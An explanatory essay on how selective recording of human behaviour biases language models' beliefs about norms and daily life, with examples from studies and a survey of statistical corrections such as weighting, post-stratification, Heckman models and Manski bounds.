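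Only the grades differed between versions, so a habit of naming small numbers can't explain the difference. But someone who sees a list of grades and is then asked to pick a number may reasonably pick a good one. Still, the effect persisted when the researchers reworded the request and when they told the model not to favor higher or lower numbers. People given a similar task also leaned toward the better grades. These results are good evidence that an ideal stated in the prompt can affect a model's answers, but weaker evidence that ideals learned in training distort what it says about ordinary life.

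Sivaprasad and colleagues also report that GPT-4's ideals were stricter than people's. GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the 36 quantities, while people's average ideal was zero for only one. For underage drinking in high school, people's average ideal was 13.7% of students. But a single answer above zero makes the average higher than zero, so most people might have answered zero, as GPT-4 did.

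### Morality learned from disputes

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict they were involved in, and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Researchers have used the forum as a source of moral judgments. The Scruples dataset by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, for example, has 625,000 judgments of 32,000 anecdotes.

The forum shows almost nothing about conduct that nobody disputes. Suppose 10,000 people decline an invitation, and 100 of them end up in a quarrel about it. Ten of these post the story, and readers blame four of them. Forum readers therefore judge declining an invitation to be wrong in 40% of the posted cases. If they would blame the same share of people in the other quarrels, and nobody would object where there was no quarrel, the rate among all 10,000 people is 0.4%. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to treat a usually harmless act as a serious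 risk.

The forum is better evidence of what makes an act worse. If readers blame people much more often when they lied about why they couldn't come, a model can learn that lying matters, provided people are equally likely to post stories with and without a lie. Similarly, a record of hikes correctly shows how much rain puts people off if hikers are equally likely to record wet and dry hikes.

Filtering the posts changes the selection but doesn't remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues used posts of this kind for ETHICS, a dataset for testing models' moral judgment, but kept only those on which voters overwhelmingly agreed. This makes the verdicts more reliable, but the remaining stories are still ones that somebody thought were worth arguing about.

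Readers also hear only one side, from a person who wants to look reasonable. They are therefore judging an account, and a witness might have reached a different verdict. This is less of a drawback for a chatbot, because its users also describe their quarrels from their own side.

It is unclear how much this affects general models, since the forum is a tiny part of their training text. Training on disputes could explain the strictness that Eriksson and colleagues found, but developers training models to be cautious could explain it equally well.

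### Records, post-training or the question?

Comparing a model before and after post-training can help identify the cause of an error. Both versions learned from the same original text, so if only the later one makes the error, selection in that text can't fully explain it.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) makes this comparison for the lack of variety in models' answers. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 attempts. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. Missing records can't explain these results, because the prompt stated the correct frequencies and the model needed no knowledge about people.

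The error, measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, rose in all three model families tested.

| Model family | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 0.3 (7 billion parameters) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The developers of another model, OLMo-2, released a version from each stage of its training. Its error was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't cause the increase. A programming version of Qwen2.5, which was instead trained on trillions more tokens of text without instructions, had an error of 0.17.

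Human raters' preferences may be part of the reason. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* describes an analysis of 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters consistently preferred familiar, typical ones. Training on such preferences would teach a model to give the most typical answer every time. All this supports Ye and colleagues' explanation for why simulated people are too alike, although even the models without post-training missed some of the targets badly.

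The form of the question matters too. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes what a model has learned about the range of possible answers from the answers it produces. Jang and colleagues show that the two can differ widely. GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it produced one answer at a time, but 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single reply.

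The researchers found a smaller gap with real opinions. On 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, having GPT-4o play 100 different people gave an error of 0.46, while asking it directly how Americans had answered gave an error of 0.22. When they had it play the same person 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. A model that produces too little variety when playing many people may still be able to predict how much real people vary.

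This can't explain the poor results on norms in 90 societies, because Eriksson and colleagues asked for averages directly. They also tried a different question and a different scale, and the models still made societies look too alike. Prompts in local languages helped only modestly. For instance, none of the four models detected the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic. The models may lack the knowledge or may be bad at turning it into numbers, and the results don't show which. The study also tested only post-trained models.

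Sivaprasad and colleagues compared the lean toward the ideal in models with and without post-training. They measured how often the sample fell on the ideal side of the average.

| Model | Before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 54 | 61 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 61 | 64 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 62 | 69 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 61 | 72 |
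| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 73 | 78 |

Most of the lean was there before post-training, so it probably comes from the text the models were first trained on or from how the researchers measured it. Post-training may have increased the lean without making the models more idealistic. If it makes them give the most common answer more consistently, as Jang and colleagues found, they will say more often that people get no parking tickets.

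To show that selected records cause an error, researchers would also need to compare a model's estimates with counts from its training text. If the records cause the error, the estimates should be wrong in the same direction as the counts. Early tests made this comparison for the frequency of actions and the colors of objects, and for colors, larger models came closer to reality than to the counts. Researchers need to test norms and daily habits the same way, and OLMo-2 would be a good model to use because its training text is public. They could count how often that text mentions kissing or reading a newspaper in each society, then check whether the model is most accurate about the norms that people write about most.

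## Which statistical corrections can recover typical behavior?

If a researcher knows the recording rate of every act, correcting the record takes only division:

estimated number of *a* = recorded number of *a* / r(a)

In the earlier example, people posted about 95 of their evenings of television, or 0.1% of the total, and 500 of their hikes, or 10%. Inverse-probability weighting divides each count by its reporting rate, which recovers the true totals of 95,000 evenings of television and 5,000 hikes. Each television post counts for 1,000 evenings and each hiking post for ten hikes. A program that inferred values from the weighted counts would correctly conclude that these people prefer television.

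Errors in the assumed recording rates carry over into the corrected estimates. If the researcher thinks people record 0.2% of their television evenings instead of 0.1%, the estimated number of television evenings falls to 47,500 and hiking's share rises from 5% to 9.5%. With a guess of 1%, hiking's share rises to 34%. In the noisily rational choice model, the inferred values shift by the logarithm of the error, so doubling one rate shifts the comparison by log 2, or 0.7, when the true difference is 2.9. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, warns that the method is extremely sensitive to such errors, because a rate wrongly estimated as tiny produces an enormous weight. Statisticians often cap the largest weights, but that brings back some of the bias.

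A recording rate of zero cannot be corrected. If people spend some evenings sitting quietly and never record them, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is consistent with any number of quiet evenings.

Reweighting works best for the stages of selection that developers control, because they can count what their own filters remove. For example, the FineWeb-Edu filter cut text about social life from 4.8% of a web sample to 1.3%, so giving the surviving text 3.7 times its normal weight would restore its original share. This would not recover the variety of the removed text, and the surviving pages may be unusually educational. Nobody has similar counts for the first stage, in which people decide what to write down.

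### An election poll of young men

Post-stratification corrects for who is in the data. The researcher divides the population into groups, or cells, estimates the behavior within each cell, and averages the results according to the cells' real sizes:

estimate = Σ N_j ŷ_j / Σ N_j

Here N_j is the number of people in cell *j* of the population and ŷ_j is the estimate for that cell. The method assumes that within each cell, the people in the data are like the people who are missing.

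Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) tried this on a highly unrepresentative sample in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*. They asked Xbox users how they would vote in the 2012 American presidential election and got 750,148 responses from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw responses pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

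The researchers sorted people into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Many cells had few or no respondents, so they used multilevel regression, which estimates a sparse cell partly from similar cells with more data. The estimate for older women in Ohio, for example, can use data on other women, older people and Ohioans. They took the cell sizes from 2008 exit polls, since figures for 2012 did not exist before the election.

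On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's support was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the median error was 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues also estimated that 49.5% of women aged 65 and over supported Obama, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll, even though probably few women of that age were playing on an Xbox.

Much of this success probably came from knowing each person's party and previous vote. Once a researcher knows that someone is a Democrat who voted for Obama in 2008, selection can distort the estimate only slightly. Few behaviors have such good predictors, and a researcher who scrapes a cooking forum often doesn't even know the writers' ages.

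Post-stratification also can't correct for which acts people record. If everyone is 100 times as likely to post about a hike as about an evening of television, hiking will be overrepresented in every demographic group. If hiking makes up 84% of the record for each group, the weighted average will also be 84%, whatever the sizes of the groups.

### How much is a big biased sample worth?

Meng derived an exact formula for the error that selection causes in an average. Let R be 1 for people who are in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the thing of interest, such as 1 for someone who votes for a candidate and 0 for someone who doesn't. The average of G in the data differs from the population average by the covariance of R and G divided by the average of R. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

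error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being in the data and G, f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of G in the population. This is algebra and needs no assumptions, as long as the recorded values are true.

A random sample keeps ρ very close to zero. Other kinds of data have no such protection, and a correlation that looks negligible can do great damage. Meng considers what would happen if pollsters had the voting plans of 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people, with a correlation of 0.005. The number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate average is approximately

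effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ² = (0.01 / 0.99) × (1 / 0.005²) ≈ 404

So 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. A small difference in response rates is enough to cause this. Suppose the voters are evenly split, and 1.05% of one side and 0.95% of the other answer. The first side then makes up 52.5% of the sample, an error of 2.5 points, which is also the standard error of a random poll of 400 people. But a pollster who treated the sample as random would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the way a larger biased sample makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

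The selection in records of daily life can be far stronger. In the hiking example, the correlation between whether someone hiked on an evening and whether that evening was recorded is 0.28. The 595 recorded evenings have an effective sample size of 0.08, so they give a worse estimate of how often people hike than one evening picked at random.

### The vaccine surveys

Survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination could be checked because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three surveys of whether American adults had received a first dose. The last column shows the result of applying Meng's formula to the surveys' errors in May 2021, assuming about half of adults were vaccinated.

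| Survey | Approximate responses per wave | Error (percentage points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 17 | 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 | 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 | 142 |

Given a population of roughly 255 million American adults, the Facebook survey's error implies a correlation of only about 0.01. Some of the error may have come from unvaccinated people who said they were vaccinated, which the formula would wrongly count as selection. Either way, the 250,000 answers were of little use for estimating the national rate.

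The Census Bureau weighted its survey by race and education, but its estimate of vaccine uptake was still 14 points too high. This was probably because, within any group such as white college graduates, people who distrusted the government were less likely both to get the vaccine and to answer the survey. This kind of weighting, called post-stratification, fails when people in the same group differ in a way that affects both their behavior and whether it is recorded.

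*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two Indian surveys. The larger had a median of 25,000 responses and an average error of 37%, compared with 2,700 responses and 14% for the smaller. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examines 34 German surveys from 2021 onward and reports that 29 were significantly wrong, with a median error of 9.8 points.

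Nobody can estimate ρ from the data alone, since the data contain only people with R = 1. Meng hopes that researchers can learn it from past cases where the true figure became known, such as earlier elections, and apply it to new ones. But ρ can change over time. Among the German surveys, seven of the eight that began by June 2021 underestimated vaccination, while most of the later ones overestimated it, so a correction learned in the spring would have made the autumn figures worse. The error may have changed direction because vaccination depended at first on access to scarce doses and later on willingness.

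### Modeling who gets recorded

In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), the economist James Heckman proposed estimating how people are selected into the data along with how they behave. For example, economists can observe a woman's wage only if she has a job, and women with jobs may differ from other women in what they could earn. Heckman treated this as a missing-variable problem, in which a researcher can estimate the missing variable and include it in the analysis.

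Suppose a researcher wants to know how long people spend cooking but has times only for people who post videos of their dinners. The model has two equations:

a person posts if aZ + u > 0

minutes of cooking = bX + e

Z stands for things that affect posting, such as age, and X for things that affect cooking time, such as the size of the family. The terms *u* and *e* cover everything else. Enthusiasm for food probably raises both, so the two are correlated, and people who post will cook for longer than others with the same X. If *u* and *e* follow bell curves, the average time among people who post is

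bX + ρσλ(aZ), where λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c)

Here ρ is the correlation between *u* and *e*, σ is the standard deviation of *e*, φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at *c*, and Φ(c) is the area under the curve to the left of *c*. λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is larger for people who were unlikely to post, because they would post only if their *u* was unusually high.

If ρ is 0.5 and σ is 20 minutes, selection adds 8 minutes to the average for people with a 50% chance of posting and 24 minutes for people with a 2% chance. The researcher estimates the first equation, calculates λ for everyone who posted, and adds it to the second equation as a variable. The estimate of *b* should then be free of the bias.

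The first equation requires data on people who didn't post, which a collection of posts can't provide. The method also needs an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects whether people get into the data but not the behavior itself. For example, an app failure that people discover only when they try to upload a video after dinner can't change how long they cooked. So if the people who still manage to post cooked for longer than usual on average, the difference shows how strongly posting depends on cooking time.

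Without an exclusion restriction, the calculation still produces an answer, but λ depends on the same variables as the second equation. Only the curve in λ then distinguishes it from those variables, and λ is almost a straight line over most of its range. *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) describes studies of prison sentences in which λ had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the severity of the crime. The researchers in those studies could get an estimate only by leaving severity out of the equation for sentence length, though severity is presumably the main determinant of sentence length.

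Valid exclusion restrictions are rare. Bushway and colleagues found potentially valid ones in only four of 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used Heckman's method. In *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, Wolfolds and Siegel (2019) found that only 54 of 165 papers on business strategy and organizations claimed to have one. In their simulations, Heckman's method without a valid restriction was often less reliable than an ordinary regression that ignored selection, particularly when the errors weren't normally distributed.

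A researcher without an exclusion restriction can still find out how much selection might matter. *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (Cook, Lee and Newberger, 2021) provides software that lets the researcher set the correlation between *u* and *e*. If the conclusion holds for every plausible value, selection is unlikely to explain it.

Researchers can also create an exclusion restriction by randomly varying what they pay people to take part. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) studied a survey about work during the pandemic that did this. A larger payment makes someone more likely to answer but can't change whether they lost their job the previous spring. The researchers also had government records for everyone, which showed that participants and nonparticipants differed greatly. They note that an analyst with only the survey would not have seen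 this. Their model, which used the random payments, gave narrower and more accurate estimates than the other methods they tried.

A cheaper approach compares people who respond at once with people who respond only after reminders. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) assumes that people who never respond differ from late responders in the same way that late responders differ from early ones. If early responders cook for 50 minutes and late ones for 40, people who never respond might cook for about 30. This assumption is reasonable if people who never respond are simply more reluctant than late responders, but not if, for example, they all work night shifts.

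Both approaches require contacting people, so they can improve a survey or a wearable-camera study but not an existing web crawl.

### What is in a picture and what people mention

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, built a similar separation into an image classifier. For the most neglected kinds of object in the COCO caption dataset, captions mentioned the object only about half as often as it appeared. A classifier trained to predict caption words therefore learns which objects people mention. Misra and colleagues split that prediction into two parts:

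h(y | image) = Σ_z r(y | z, image) × v(z | image)

Here *z* is whether an object, such as a bicycle, is in the image, and *y* is whether the caption mentions it. The presence classifier *v* estimates whether the bicycle is there, and the relevance classifier *r* estimates whether a person would mention it. Their combination, *h*, predicts whether the caption mentions it. If a bicycle is 90% likely to be present and people mention half of such bicycles, *h* is 45%, assuming nobody mentions an absent one. Training compares only *h* with the captions, so *v* can stay high even when the caption doesn't mention a bicycle.

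The table gives mean average precision, a score that is higher when a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones. The baseline is a similar classifier without the split.

| Test | Baseline | Presence (*v*) | Caption prediction (*h*) | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects actually in COCO images | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 76.3 |
| Words in COCO captions | 34.0 | 35.1 | 36.3 | – |
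| Tags on Flickr photos | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 | – |

Only the first row tests whether the classifier can tell what is actually in an image. The split closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a classifier trained on true labels. But *v* scored barely higher than *h* on that test, so most of the gain didn't come from removing the reporting bias at the end. Misra and colleagues point out that large objects of these kinds have relatively reliable captions, which leaves less bias to correct. The doubled score on Flickr shows that the classifier got better at predicting people's tags, which were incomplete.

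The formula alone doesn't determine the split, because a low rate of mentions could mean that bicycles are rare or that people find them dull, and both explanations can fit the captions equally well. Misra and colleagues began training by treating mention and presence as the same, then let them differ. In their main version, *v* also looked for the object in separate parts of the image, while *r* used a summary of the whole scene. These choices help separate *v* from *r*, but they can't guarantee the right answer.

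The approach needs evidence of what people didn't mention. A photo shows a bicycle whether or not the caption mentions it, but a diary that doesn't mention washing the dishes contains no other evidence of whether the writer washed them.

### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

In many records, a mention shows that something happened, but no mention could mean that it didn't happen or that it happened and nobody mentioned it. Learning from data like this is called positive-unlabeled learning. For example, a researcher might have electricity readings for 10,000 evenings and any posts about cooking on those evenings. Evenings with a post are positive examples, and the rest are unlabeled.

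Elkan and Noto published a simple method in 2008. It assumes that people post about a fixed fraction *c* of the evenings when they cook, whatever the dinner was like. Then

P(post | readings) = c × P(cooked | readings)

The researcher trains a classifier to predict from the readings which evenings have posts, then divides its output by *c*, the share of cooking evenings that people post about, to estimate the probability that someone cooked. The classifier's average output over evenings with posts estimates *c* if the readings make it clear when someone cooked. If that average is 20% and there are 600 posts, people cooked on about 600 / 0.2, or 3,000, evenings.

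The estimate is wrong when people are more likely to post about some dinners than others. Suppose they cook 1,000 elaborate dinners and 4,000 simple ones, and write posts about 50% of the elaborate dinners and 5% of the simple ones. That makes 500 posts about elaborate dinners and 200 about simple ones. If the readings distinguish the two kinds, the average output over evenings with posts is (500 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.05) / 700, or 37%. The method then estimates that people cooked on 1,885 evenings instead of 5,000, and the dinners it misses are the simple ones, which are most of what people eat.

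The method also requires the unlabeled evenings to be representative of all evenings. Electricity readings include evenings when nobody posted anything, but web text doesn't.

### Assuming nothing about selection

Charles Manski, who earlier worked with Lerman on choice-based samples, asked what data can establish if a researcher assumes nothing at all about selection. The unrecorded cases could then all be one thing or all be the other. If a fraction *f* of cases is in the record and a share *p* of those are hikes, the true share of hikes lies between

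f × p and f × p + (1 − f)

In the hiking example, *f* is 0.6% and *p* is 84%, so hikes make up between 0.5% and 99.9% of evenings. This range is almost useless, but narrowing it requires an assumption beyond what the record shows.

Weak assumptions can narrow the estimate considerably. If people are at least as likely to record a hike as an evening of television, the true share of hikes can't be higher than the 84% in the record. If a researcher is confident that people are between 20 and 200 times as likely to record a hike, the true share must be between 3% and 21%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that these people prefer television. Reporting it is often more honest than calculating a single figure from one chosen recording rate.

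### Anchoring predictions to a small random sample

A small random sample can correct a model's predictions even if nobody knows why they are wrong. Statisticians call one version of this prediction-powered inference. The researcher has a model predict the behavior of everyone in a population, then measures it for a few people chosen at random:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (truth − prediction) in the sample

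Suppose a language model trained on too many posts about hiking predicts, from people's ages and addresses, that 12% of a town's residents hiked last Tuesday. In a random sample of 1,000 residents, 5% hiked, while the model's predictions for the same people average 12.4%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (5 − 12.4), or 4.6%. The model's bias affects both averages of its predictions, so it cancels out.

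The better the model distinguishes people who hiked from those who didn't, the more it helps. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with what people actually did, and the researcher scales them properly, the sample of 1,000 gives an estimate about as precise as 5,300 people would give without the model. With a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent is only about 1,100 people. Language models have often been poor at predicting what individuals do, so for many behaviors most of the information would still come from the sample.

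The sample has to be random, but real samples are missing the people who refuse to take part. The American crime victimization survey, for instance, covered only about 41% of the people it was meant to. Paying people randomly chosen amounts to take part can help correct for refusals, and methods such as randomized response can help with behavior people want to hide. The sample must also come from the right population, since a random sample of YouTube videos shows what people upload but not how they spend their evenings.

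Large administrative datasets can be more accurate than random samples when they cover much of the population. Meng compares a survey of 1% of a population, in which 60% of people respond, with an administrative dataset that covers 80%. The administrative dataset is more accurate unless the correlation between being recorded and the value being measured is over 26 times as strong as in the survey. If the dataset covers half of the population, the threshold falls to about 13 times. Payroll or vaccination records may cover that much of a population, but writing and video cover only a tiny fraction of what people do.

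### What the records can't supply

All these methods need some information from outside the record. This information is usually easiest to get when the selection comes from a developer's own filters and hardest when it comes from people's choices about what to write down.

| Method | What it needs to know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | The recording rate of each act | A rate is wrong or zero |
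| Post-stratification | The real size of each group | Recorded people differ from others in their group, or everyone over-records the same acts |
| Heckman's model | Facts about unrecorded people, and something that affects only recording | Nothing affects recording alone, or the errors don't follow bell curves |
| Meng's formula | The correlation between the behavior and being recorded | The correlation changes after researchers measure it |
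| Separating presence from mention | Evidence of the act apart from the mention | The act left no other trace |
| Positive-unlabeled learning | Data on typical cases, including unrecorded ones | People prefer to record certain kinds of the act |
| Manski's bounds | The fraction of all cases in the record | It stays correct, but the range is too wide to use |
| Random sample with predictions | The truth about a few randomly chosen people | Too many of them refuse or lie |
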